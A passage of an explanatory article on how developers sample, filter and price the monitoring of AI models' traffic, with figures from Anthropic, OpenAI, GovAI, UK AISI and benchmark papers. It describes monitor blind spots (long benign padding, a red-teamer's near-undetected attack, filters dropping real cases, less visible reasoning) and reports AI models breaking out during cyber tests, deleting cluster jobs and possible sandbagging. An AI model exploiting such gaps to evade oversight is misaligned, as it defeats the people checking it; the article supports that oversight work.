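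This gain depends on guessing correctly where the misbehavior is. If all ten daily cases were in the conversations without tools, the monitor would catch one about every two months, compared with one every twelve and a half days under uniform sampling. That is a good reason to keep a reasonable share of the reads for traffic that seems safe.

### Cheap signals and the traffic they pass over

Triggered selection picks conversations based on something in their records. A check that needs little computing power, such as a word search or a small model, runs on every conversation, and the monitor reads the ones it flags. Monitoring software from the vendor Latitude works roughly this way. Its simplest checks, for problems such as empty replies, cost nothing and run on every eligible session. Checks that need a language model run on a sample, but if the screening finds evidence of a particular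 problem, the check for that problem runs regardless of its sampling rate.

Latitude samples sessions in which nothing stood out. Those sessions matter because triggered selection finds only misbehavior that sets off the trigger. If the model starts misbehaving in a new way that the trigger doesn't detect, a developer who reads only triggered conversations will see no change.

Suppose the service in the example adds a check that takes little compute and flags 0.5% of all conversations, including 60% of the bad ones. The monitor reads every flagged conversation plus a random 0.5% of the rest, so it still reads about 100,000 conversations a day. Over 100 days, the service has a billion conversations, of which about 1,000 are bad.

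| | Check responds | Check doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5 million | 995 million |
| Cases of misbehavior | 600 | 400 |
| Share that the monitor reads | 100% | 0.5% |
| Cases that it reads | 600 | 2 |
| Expected catches | 480 | 1.6 |

Uniform sampling would have caught about eight cases in the same period. But the monitor now reads a very unrepresentative sample. Dividing the catches by the number of conversations read and adjusting for the monitor's recall would give a misbehavior rate of 60 in a million, when the true rate is one in a million.

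Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this. Each confirmed catch counts as 1 divided by the chance that the monitor had of reading that conversation. A catch among the triggered conversations counts as 1, since the monitor reads them all. A catch in the remainder counts as 1/0.005, or 200, because for every such case that the monitor reads there are on average 199 that it doesn't. The developer adds up the weights and divides by the monitor's recall:

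estimated cases = (sum of 1/q for each confirmed catch) ÷ r

If the monitor catches 480 triggered cases and two others in the random sample, the estimate is (480 + 2 × 200) ÷ 0.8 = 1,100 cases, or 1.1 in a million. Without the random sample, the estimate would have been 480 ÷ 0.8 = 600, and the data would not have shown that 40% of the cases were missing.

The weighted estimate is right on average, but a few catches with large weights can change it a lot. With one catch in the remainder instead of two, it would have been 850, and with three it would have been 1,350. The large weights also make false alarms more harmful. The random sample of the remainder produces about 5,000 of them in 100 days, and each one a reviewer mistakes for a real case adds 250 to the estimate. The calculation assumes the monitor recognizes 80% of the cases in both groups. Cases that the simple check misses may well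 be subtler, so the developer should measure recall separately for them, using planted cases that don't set off the check.

Weighting can't correct for records that have no chance of selection, because it divides by that chance. Every record the monitor can see should therefore have at least a small chance of selection, however harmless it looks. The blogger thezvi makes the same recommendation in *Anthropic Risk Report*, but on the grounds that a model may work out which of its outputs nobody reads.

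Anthropic used a trigger on a large scale after its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it open. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and disclosed three incidents on July 30, 2026. Its search for relevant transcripts had missed one set, and in August it found a fourth incident in that set, from January.

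It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude read those. This turned up the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The result is reassuring about incidents of this kind, since the scan was broad and found every known case. But Anthropic already knew that those four involved the internet, which the scan was designed to detect. Only a random sample of the other 472 million transcripts could show how often a model did something equally serious without leaving such signs.

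### Anthropic's many rates

Anthropic's offline monitoring of its own internal traffic combines strata, triggers and random sampling. One of its two monitors, Claude Opus 4.6, reads only the model's replies, while the other, Claude Opus 4.8, also reads the prompts. The Risk Report, as quoted by thezvi, describes the rates that applied to most internal users.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share |
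|---|---|---|
| Replies with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Reply only | All |
| Replies with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Reply only | 5% |
| Steps in the most common coding agents where a tool call might have an impact | Prompt and reply | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and reply | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Prompt and reply | 0.02%, not consistently |
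| Anything that the reply-only monitor flags | Prompt and reply | All |

The reply-only monitor triggers the more thorough one, and the lower rates provide the random sample needed alongside such a trigger. A confirmed case found only through the 25% sample would represent about four cases, and one found only through the 0.2% sample would represent about 500. The lowest rate, 0.02%, is less useful for such estimates. A case from that sample would represent 5,000 if Anthropic applied the rate consistently, but if it doesn't, the real chance of selection is unknown. Anthropic also excludes some non-coding use from offline monitoring entirely, although it logs most of that traffic.

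The sampling rates understate how much of the agents' work is monitored. According to ai.rud.is, roughly half of the text from agent software reaches the prompt-and-reply monitor at some point. That is twice the monitor's highest sampling rate, probably in part because each prompt repeats earlier steps.

Researchers review only about 50 trajectories a week by hand, after a further automated stage filters out common false alarms and summarizes the most worrying actions. The monitor in the running example would send them 700 false alarms a week. thezvi reports that Anthropic's filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but that in two cases it also removed most of the real ones. A higher sampling rate does little good if the filter then removes the additional real alarms.

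### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

OpenAI uses a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking to check more than 99.9% of the traffic from the coding agents that its own employees use. The monitor reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end, classifies any problem by category and severity, and sends suspicious cases to people.

By March 2026 the monitor had run for five months and checked tens of millions of trajectories. Tarre reports that about 1,000 conversations had set off alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation had reached the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behavior such as coherent scheming.

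Reading nearly all traffic almost removes sampling luck from the result. If a misbehavior occurred in one trajectory in a million, a monitor with 80% recall would catch about 16 cases in 20 million trajectories. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, it would probably catch none. But a finding of "none at the highest severity" still depends on whether the monitor can recognize such a case. OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in open-ended real traffic. The monitor did flag every interaction that employees had reported on their own. This is a useful check, but it covers only behavior obvious enough for an employee to notice.

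OpenAI's thousand alerts in five months come to about 46 a week, close to the 50 or so trajectories that Anthropic's researchers review. The figures aren't fully comparable because OpenAI's count leaves out minor alerts. Even so, human reviewers at the two companies seem to have a similar load, although the companies' monitors read very different shares of the traffic.

### What the 0.2% sample had to do with the incidents

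In the Risk Report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", mainly because of recent cybersecurity incidents. ai.rud.is states that all of these incidents happened in the traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic's own posts are only partly consistent with this claim.

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed on July 30 occurred during its regular pre-release tests, in an environment that an outside partner had built. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's earlier monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run with third parties. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. These incidents could therefore have fallen in the 0.2% group. The blog also counts actions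 by Claude Mythos 5 on the live internet during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute ran those tests itself, so it is hard to see how they could belong to Anthropic's internal traffic.

If the 0.2% rate did apply to the incidents that Anthropic found in its own tests, its effect would have depended heavily on whether the monitor sampled whole runs or single steps. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A monitor that sampled 0.2% of whole runs would have had a 1.4% chance of reading at least one of the seven, while one that sampled 0.2% of steps, each with its history, could easily have read part of several, because runs that long contain many steps.

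Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, listed wider coverage of internal monitoring as one of the company's aims. By August 31, the company had extended offline monitoring to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage". It was also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, as had happened with the deleted jobs. For its own evaluations, it added a real-time check for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. If the check detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside testers who run its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to continuously monitor the models' reasoning, actions and network activity.

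### When to read everything

OpenAI can read nearly all of its internal coding traffic because there isn't much of it. Twenty million trajectories in five months would be about 130,000 a day, not far above the 100,000 conversations the monitor reads in the running example, though a coding session is usually much longer than a chat. Reading all 10 million of the example's conversations would take a hundred times as much work, most of it on ordinary chats in which a single failure does limited harm.

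Internal agents also have more opportunity to do damage, because they may have access to the code behind a company's safeguards or to a computing cluster that holds other people's work. A developer may therefore want to stop an action before it happens, and a monitor can stop only the actions it checks. OpenAI has since enabled a monitor for long-running sessions to pause the model and alert the user, which would offer little protection if the monitor checked only one session in a hundred.

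For agents with access to sensitive systems, it makes sense to read every trajectory, then improve coverage and recall. For an ordinary chatbot with millions of users, a random sample is better, with higher sampling rates for riskier uses and a lightweight check to pick out suspicious conversations. The hardest case is a coding agent used by millions of customers, because it combines heavy traffic with the power to delete their files. The developer needs a lightweight check that covers every action and can block the worst ones, a stronger monitor for whatever the check flags, and a random sample of the rest to find problems the check misses.

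## Making the check reliable enough for rare misbehavior

A monitor has to classify every record it reads, however much of the traffic a developer samples. Its classifications are often wrong, unlike the processor faults that trigger GWP-ASan reports. When misbehavior is rare, even a low false alarm rate produces far more false flags than real ones.

### Why almost every flag is false

The monitor in the running example raises about 100 false alarms a day and catches 0.08 real cases, so about one flag in 1,250 is real. The share of flags that are real is the monitor's precision. It depends on the prevalence p, the recall r and the false alarm rate f:

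precision = (p × r) ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Precision doesn't depend on the sampling rate. If the monitor read all 10 million conversations, it would catch eight real cases and raise 10,000 false alarms a day, the same ratio as in a sample. Better recall wouldn't help much either. Even if the monitor never missed a case, only one flag in 1,000 would be real. The false alarm rate matters far more. For half the flags to be real, it would have to fall from 1,000 per million harmless conversations to about 0.8.

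The same monitor would work well against a more common problem. If the misbehavior occurred in one conversation in 1,000, about 44% of the flagged conversations would contain it.

Real monitors can have higher false alarm rates than the one in the example. In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic reported that the monitor that reads both prompts and replies flagged 1% of the internal traffic it checked. If nearly all of that traffic was harmless, the false alarm rate was about ten times the rate in the example.

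### What filters and reviewers lose

Developers usually put a filter between the monitor and the people who review its flags. Anthropic's filter removed 95% of the flags from this monitor. To see whether the filter also removed real cases, the company added five transcripts from an internal red-teaming exercise to a day's traffic, and four of them got through the filter.

The table applies these figures to 100 days of the running example. It also assumes that human reviewers recognize 90% of the real cases they read and never mistake a false alarm for a real case.

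| Stage | Real cases | Harmless conversations | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1,000 | 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |
| Monitor reads | 10 | 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Monitor flags | 8 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,250 |
| Filter passes on | 6.4 | 500 | 1 in 79 |
| Reviewers confirm | 5.8 | 0 | All |

Reviewers now read about five flags a day instead of 100, but the recall of the whole pipeline falls to 58% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9), so the developer confirms a case about every 17 days instead of every 12.5.

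A stricter filter can look better to reviewers while catching fewer real cases. Suppose the filter in the example cut false alarms 185-fold, as Anthropic's did by August, but kept only 40% of the real cases. In 100 days, reviewers would receive 54 false alarms and 3.2 real cases, so about one flag in 18 would be real. They would see much higher precision, but they couldn't tell from their queue that the filter had removed 60% of the flagged real cases.

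It also matters which cases the filter removes. thezvi argues that random losses would probably be tolerable, because enough cases would still get through to reveal a problem. But if the filter consistently removes the same kind of case, reviewers may never see that kind.

Anthropic's April update contains a likely example. Claude Mythos Preview twice mistakenly deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the filter did not pass them on, probably because it focused on the risks that Anthropic considers most serious. The filter might well have held back a third deletion for the same reason.

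### Measuring recall with planted cases

To measure recall, a developer needs records known to contain misbehavior. Real cases accumulate too slowly, since the monitor in the example reads only one every ten days and nobody learns of the ones it misses. Developers therefore construct records of misbehavior, called planted cases, and count how many the monitor flags.

The result depends heavily on the cases used. Anthropic tested its prompt-and-reply monitor, then running on Claude Opus 4.6, on many sets of records. One tester from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks looking for ways to get past Anthropic's monitoring.

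| Records | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behavior | 100% |
| Simulated agent tasks with a harmful side task (SHADE-Arena) | 97% |
| Hard cases from a monitoring benchmark (MonitorBench) | 87% |
| The same hard cases after 200,000 tokens of harmless text | 63% |
| The same hard cases with 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | 32% |
| Internal transcripts chosen for reckless behavior or security risk | 5 of 7 |
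| The METR tester's best attack strategy | About 0% |

A single recall figure, such as the 80% in the running example, does not show how much recall varies between kinds of transcript. The monitor flagged every synthetic transcript but almost none from the best attack strategy. Long stretches of harmless text also made misbehavior much harder to detect. Anthropic notes that the test with harmless text before and after the misbehavior is less like its real setup, in which the monitor runs many times during one transcript.

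Planted cases may be easier to catch than real ones. The people who write them usually have a particular kind of misbehavior in mind, often the kind the monitor's instructions describe. They also tend to make the misbehavior clear enough that everyone will agree on the label. The monitor flagged all the synthetic transcripts but only five of the seven internal ones. That difference is in the expected direction, though seven transcripts are too few to settle the question.

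Some planted cases are harder to catch than anything a model is likely to do unprompted. The METR tester's best strategy took a lot of skilled work, and Anthropic considers it unlikely that Mythos Preview would find and reliably exploit the monitor's weaknesses without being told about them. A developer needs both easy and hard cases, with separate results for each, because a combined average depends on how many of each the developer included.

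Known real cases can also help test a monitor. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, revised a monitor for cheating several times to reduce false alarms. It then estimated how many cases the monitor missed by testing it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. Because the monitor may still miss some cases, the institute treats its counts as lower bounds. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts passed a similar check by finding the four known incidents again. But known cases are probably easier to notice than undiscovered ones.

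The developer should insert planted cases where real records enter the pipeline, without telling the reviewers, and count how many the reviewers escalate. Anthropic's test of its filter covered part of this pipeline, but with only five transcripts. A filter that kept just half of all real cases would still let through at least four out of five about 19% of the time. Anthropic did not run a similar test on the filter for its reply-only monitor, and it regularly changed its filters without measuring the effect on recall.

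### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy, concludes in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* that what Anthropic and OpenAI have published isn't enough for outsiders to judge the overall effectiveness of this kind of monitoring. As far as GovAI knows, no other company has published anything about its offline monitoring.

GovAI criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag planted attacks but not how often those attacks reach human review. It also gives little weight to OpenAI's check against employees' own reports, which may cover only obvious cases.

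The criticism of Anthropic is slightly too strong, because the company did report that four of the five planted transcripts got past its filter. thezvi's account of the August report suggests that Anthropic has since published more about what the filter loses. But neither company has given outsiders enough information to calculate the chance that a real attack would lead to a response.

GovAI recommends that companies:

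1. Report the fraction of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment.
2. Report the fraction of planted attacks that the pipeline sends to human review.
3. Report the fraction of those attacks that the reviewers escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make planted attacks resemble the attacks that a misaligned model might really carry out.

If planted attacks resemble real ones, multiplying the first three figures gives the chance that a single attack gets a response. In the running example, that chance is 1% × 64% × 90%, or about 0.6%. Without the third figure, an outsider would have to assume that reviewers never miss anything. The fifth recommendation is the hardest to verify, because nobody has a representative collection of real attacks to compare with the planted ones.

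### How monitors perform on benchmarks

Public benchmarks make comparisons between monitors fairer because every monitor reads the same records. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of records. Each pair shows two responses to the same task, one in which the model misbehaves and one in which it behaves properly.

The benchmark covers three kinds of misbehavior: safety violations, such as harmful answers and insecure code; sycophancy and bias, where a hint in the prompt leads the model to a wrong answer; and specification gaming, where the model exploits a loophole to appear successful without doing the task as intended.

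The monitors missed anywhere from under 10% to about 70% of misbehavior. Those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. Requiring a monitor to quote evidence for its flags reduced its misses on safety violations but sharply increased its false alarms. The monitors did poorly on sycophancy with or without this requirement, perhaps because the evidence is often spread through the whole record.

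A larger model was not always a better monitor. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), missed many cases. But Llama 3.1 raised many false alarms at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. One small model, Qwen3-4B, missed far fewer cases in the version that reasons before answering than in its ordinary version.

Yang and colleagues also trained the ordinary version of Qwen3-4B to be a better monitor. After training on insecure code, it missed none of the insecure code in the test, compared with 59% before, and wrongly flagged only 3% of the harmless code. But it missed 86% of the specification gaming in coding tasks, up from 49% before training. Training on the full collection of 153,581 examples still left it missing 70%. Training a monitor on known failures can therefore make it worse at finding new ones, and finding new ones is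 a major reason to sample real traffic.

These results come from January 2026, and Yang and colleagues chose mainly inexpensive models, so the best current monitors probably miss less. The benchmark also has too few harmless records to show whether a monitor is precise enough for rare misbehavior. With 1,505 of them, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce only one or two false alarms. A developer can measure such a low rate better on real traffic, where nearly every record is harmless.

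### What the monitor sees and what it judges

A monitor's instructions can matter as much as the model it runs on. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 monitor setups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, covering two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In a prompt injection attack, the agent follows a malicious instruction contained in an email or other outside text it reads.

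The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it wrongly flagged at most 10% of the harmless transcripts. The table shows the share of attacks that each of four setups then caught. All four used the open-weight model Gemma 4 26B.

| What the monitor sees | What it judges | Decomposition | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current message | The agent's action | 78% | 82% |
| Full history | The intent behind the tasks | 96% | No usable threshold |
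| Full history | The agent's current action | 94% | 99.7% |
| Quotes that a model picks from the history | How suspicious the quotes are | 93% | 99.5% |

When the monitor judged the intent behind the tasks, its false alarm rate on the injection transcripts never fell below 63%. All of these transcripts contain a malicious instruction, including the harmless ones, in which the agent ignores it, so a monitor has to look at what the agent did to tell them apart. Once the monitor judged the agent's actions, seeing the full history helped, although Arike and colleagues have found that monitors often do better when they see less. The setup with selected quotes builds on their work.

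Refusals caused a similar problem. Pramod and colleagues made versions of the decomposition transcripts in which the agent refuses instead of taking its first harmful action. With most models, even the monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28–48% of these transcripts. A popular service refuses many requests, so a monitor with this weakness could fill the review queue with cases in which the model behaved well.

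The researchers also checked whether each monitor's first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attack. For decomposition attacks, the first flag from monitors that judged actions fell in this window in only 33–50% of cases, and most of the others came too early. Timing is crucial for a monitor that blocks actions but matters less for offline monitoring, where a reviewer can read the whole transcript. Even then, an early flag may point the reviewer to the wrong place.

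Even the best results in the table fall far short of what rare misbehavior requires. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the monitor in the running example would raise 10,000 false alarms a day, or at least 100,000 for each real case. A developer would have to set a much stricter threshold, and the monitor would then catch fewer attacks. The transcripts are also synthetic. One Gemma model wrote all the agents' replies and simulated the tools' responses, so results on real traffic could differ.

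### If the reasoning is no longer visible

Monitors for agents often read the agent's written reasoning (its chain of thought) as well as its actions. The reasoning can reveal why an agent did something, which may be the only difference between sabotage and an honest mistake. In its April update, Anthropic estimated that its monitoring had high recall for most of the risks a coding agent poses, but not for deliberate underperformance. Such underperformance looks much like ordinary failure to a monitor that can't read the agent's reasoning.

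Models' written reasoning may not remain a useful source of evidence. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* uses interviews with 25 experts to describe how oversight could weaken. In December 2026, the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues (2026), found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. If that is right, ordinary progress in AI will probably make the written reasoning less informative.

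Training can also make written reasoning less useful to a monitor. If the reasoning affects a model's reward, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good rather than revealing what it is doing. According to thezvi, Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning to its reward calculations in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic believes this made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful to monitors. It found more of these errors after thinking it had removed almost all of them.

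Even a model that needs to reason in writing may not reveal enough, as *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) warns in its title. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists, in order, five conditions that must all hold for monitoring of written reasoning to work. One is that the monitor catches the harm, which it can fail to do if it is weak or colludes with the model. The paper proposes an indicator for each condition so that a developer can see which one failed first.

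The recall a monitor would lose without the reasoning depends on the misbehavior. On SHADE-Arena, Anthropic's prompt-and-reply monitor caught 97% of the attempts by agents that reasoned at length and 94% of those by agents that didn't. The agents' actions were evidently suspicious enough on their own. But Anthropic's reply-only monitor takes only replies with extended reasoning, so it would have no input if a model stopped producing that reasoning. Developers should measure recall again for each new model, both with and without its reasoning.

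### Checking that the monitor is running

A monitor that has stopped working produces no flags, which can look like good behavior. That helps explain how Anthropic's filters against biological weapons could be off for its contractors for eleven months without anyone noticing. The Next Web reports that the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of flags, and was meant only for internal use. Anthropic's February risk report, published during the gap, had not considered these contractor platforms as a source of risk.

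Claude Sonnet 5 later reviewed the stored transcripts and flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams using the same systems, and 378 came from other deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the tests. The worst they found was a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that other similar gaps were now more likely to exist.

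The review also suggests how the company could have noticed sooner. The 1,197 flags average three or four a day over eleven months. If the live filters would have raised flags at anything like that rate, a week without one should have looked suspicious. The monitor in the running example should raise about 100 false alarms a day, so a day with none would almost certainly mean that something had broken.

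The developer has to count flags separately for each source of traffic, because the total may not show that the monitor has stopped reading one of them. If a source supplies 1% of the records that the monitor reads, losing it would reduce the daily false alarms from about 100 to 99, which is well within normal variation. But that source should produce about one false alarm a day, so the chance of a week with none is only about 1 in 1,000 if the monitor is still reading it. The developer can also compare the number of records the monitor has read with the number it should have read, which would reveal the loss even if flags were very rare.

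Planted cases can test whether traffic reaches the monitor, as well as the monitor's judgment, but only if they take the same route as real traffic. At Anthropic, a setting kept the filters from running on the contractors' conversations. A test request sent through a contractor's account, followed by a check that a flag had reached the review queue, could have exposed the gap on the first day. Planted cases sent directly to the filters would have missed it because they would have bypassed the faulty setting.

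## What live monitoring costs

GWP-ASan adds almost no overhead to a program. A monitor for an AI model is usually another AI model, which uses computing power for everything it reads. It may also make users wait, its false alarms take up reviewers' time, and it needs access to conversations that people may consider private.

### The price of reading a conversation

AI companies charge by the token, which is about three-quarters of an English word. Text that a model writes costs more than text it reads, often five times as much. OpenAI has a third, lower rate for cached text, which the model has recently processed and can partly reuse. The price of one check is therefore

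cost = (new tokens read × input price) + (cached tokens read × cached price) + (tokens written × output price)

The daily cost is this amount times n × q, the number of conversations the monitor reads in a day.

Suppose that an average conversation in the running example has 3,000 tokens, the monitor's instructions add 1,000, and the monitor writes 200 tokens to explain its verdict. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, with both prices halved for work that can wait. At the halved prices, each check costs 0.8 cents for reading and 0.2 cents for writing, or 1 cent in total. The table gives daily costs for this model and three others, including two at the half-price rates in OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

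| Monitor | All 10 million conversations | 1% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $200,000 | $2,000 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $100,000 | $1,000 | $20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $50,000 | $500 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $2,500 | $25 | $0.50 |

These cost estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. If Opus 5.5 wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, its costs would nearly triple. The estimates also use the prices customers pay, and a developer that runs its own model presumably spends less.

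If the service itself runs on Opus 5.5, and the model writes 1,000 of the 3,000 tokens in each conversation, each conversation costs at least 2.8 cents to serve at standard prices. Using Opus 5.5 to check every conversation would add up to 36% to the cost of serving them, and checking 1% of conversations would add less than 0.4%.

Sampling lowers the total cost of monitoring but not the cost per catch. With Opus 5.5, the developer spends an average of $12,500 on computing per case caught, whether the monitor reads 1% of conversations or all of them. At 0.02%, the developer would spend only $20 a day but wait an average of 625 days for a catch.

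### Re-reading an agent's work

Agents are more expensive to monitor, because a monitor that checks every step may have to read the whole history each time. If each step adds L tokens and the task has T steps, one reading at the end takes L × T tokens. Reading the full history after every step takes

L × (1 + 2 + ... + T) = L × T × (T + 1) ÷ 2

Doubling a task's length doubles the cost of a single reading but roughly quadruples the cost of re-reading. The next table shows the cost of monitoring a task of 100 steps, each 1,000 tokens long, using Opus 5.5 at standard prices and 200 tokens per verdict. It leaves out the cost of the monitor's instructions.

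| What the monitor reads | Tokens read | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The whole task, once at the end | 100,000 | $0.40 |
| Each step alone, without its history | 100,000 | $0.80 |
| The history so far, after every tenth step | 550,000 | $2.24 |
| The history so far, after every step | 5.05 million | $20.60 |
| The same, with caching | 5.05 million | $1.89 |

Caching saves so much because Anthropic charges only 5% of the normal input price when Opus 5.5 re-reads cached text. But at the lowest storage price, the text stays cached for only five minutes, so an agent that waits longer for a tool can lose the discount. Having the monitor read each step alone also costs little, but the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested caught fewer attacks when they were given only the current message.

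For 500-step tasks, sampling 0.2% of steps, each with its history, is far more likely to check at least part of a task than sampling 0.2% of whole tasks, but it costs about 250 times as much. Averaged over all tasks, the monitor checks one step per task and reads about 250,000 tokens of history, compared with 1,000 tokens per task when sampling whole tasks.

### Classifiers and probes

A developer can make each check cheap enough to run on everything by using a classifier, a smaller model trained only to sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless.

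Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers checked users' prompts with one classifier and Claude's replies with another. Both were trained on artificial examples generated from a written "constitution" of what Claude may and may not help with. To estimate the overhead, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) counts the tokens each classifier would process and generate on a random sample of 1,000 real Claude.ai exchanges. The trained classifiers generated at most one token each, so nearly all of the cost came from processing input. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design.

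A probe is a simple classifier that reuses the guarded model's activations, the thousands of intermediate numbers a language model computes as it processes each token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labeled examples and adds up the results. A high total suggests that the text is harmful.

Monitoring a model with a probe takes very little computing power. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

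### Cascades

A cascade uses triggered selection, running an expensive check only on what a cheap one flags. A flag from the cheap check triggers the expensive check instead of a refusal, so the cheap check can raise many false alarms without bothering users.

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic first built a cascade from two classifiers. The smaller one cost about a third as much to run as the larger one and sent about 10% of traffic on to it. If one run of the larger classifier costs 1 unit, the average exchange cost 0.33 units at the first stage and 0.1 at the second, so the smaller classifier accounted for about 77% of the total.

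The researchers then replaced the smaller classifier with a probe, which takes almost no compute to run and passed on only 5.5% of traffic. The compute needed fell to about an eighth. Anthropic puts the overhead of the final system at about 1% of compute.

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The researchers compare this with the 0.38% reported for the 2025 classifiers, but their own version of that design flagged only 0.073%. The cascade and the probe therefore probably explain little of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05%.

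Google DeepMind has also deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their best probes performed about as well as large language models used as classifiers, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Their cascade uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low, and uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the rest.

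The cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Flash but cost only about 2% as much as using Flash alone, presumably because the prompts sent to Flash were shorter than average. It also made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone, although the uncertainty in the error rates is large.

If a probe in the running example passed 5.5% of conversations to Opus 5.5, the second stage would cost $5,500 a day, compared with $100,000 a day if Opus read every conversation.

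### Why a cheap screen still needs a random sample

These results seem to make sampling unnecessary. A monitor that checks 1% of traffic misses 99% of the misbehavior, so a screen that checks all traffic would catch far more even if it missed half the cases.

This argument is convincing for failures the developer already knows about. But a screen, like any trigger, can miss failures it wasn't built to detect.

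A screen can miss even a familiar failure if it appears in an unfamiliar setting. Kramár and colleagues trained a simple probe on short prompts. The probe averaged its scores over the whole text, and it missed 14% of the attacks in short prompts but 99% of those in very long ones, probably because a few harmful sentences hardly change an average over so much text. The researchers had thought to test for this problem, so they could fix it with a probe that used the highest average from any stretch of ten tokens. That probe missed only 3% of the attacks in long prompts.

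A screen can also check for the wrong thing. In tests by Pramod and colleagues, monitors that judged intent instead of actions could hardly detect prompt injection.

Calculator hacking is a good example of a failure that nobody would have built a screen for in advance. The audit by Williams and colleagues would have found it in a representative sample. If it were as common in the running example's conversations as in GPT-5.4's replies, a 1% sample would contain about 35 cases a day, and a 0.02% sample about five a week.

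A random sample is much less useful for finding a new failure as rare as the one in the running example. The monitor would seldom read a case, and would have to recognize it without instructions on what to look for. A cheap screen would probably miss it too. Still, the sample costs little compared with what it might reveal. Adding a 1% random sample to the cascade in the example would raise the daily cost from $5,500 to about $6,500.

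A developer can also pay for a strong monitor to read all of the highest-risk traffic. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use in customer traffic for misaligned behavior, "with significant compute cost". Astra is the first of its models to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the company's safety framework, which helps explain why OpenAI considers the expense worthwhile. A random sample adds little when a strong monitor already reads all the traffic, unless an even better monitor reads the sample.

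### Waiting time

Offline monitoring doesn't delay users, because it happens after the model has replied or acted. A check that can block a reply or an action has to finish first, or at least keep up with the model. A two-second check before each of an agent's 100 steps would add more than three minutes to the task.

Anthropic's newer classifiers check a reply in small batches of tokens while the model is writing it, so users don't have to wait for a review of the finished text. A probe adds even less delay because it uses activations the model has already computed. But users may still notice a pause if a suspicious reply has to pass the second stage of a cascade before they see any more of it.

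Faster checks also cost more. Anthropic charges twice the standard price for Opus 5.5 in fast mode and half the standard price for batch work, so an urgent check can cost four times as much as one that can wait.

False alarms harm users more when the monitor can block replies. If the monitor in the running example read all traffic and blocked everything it flagged, it would wrongly interrupt about 10,000 conversations a day. With offline monitoring, those users would notice nothing, but reviewers would have about 10,000 more flags to check each day.

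### Reviewers' hours

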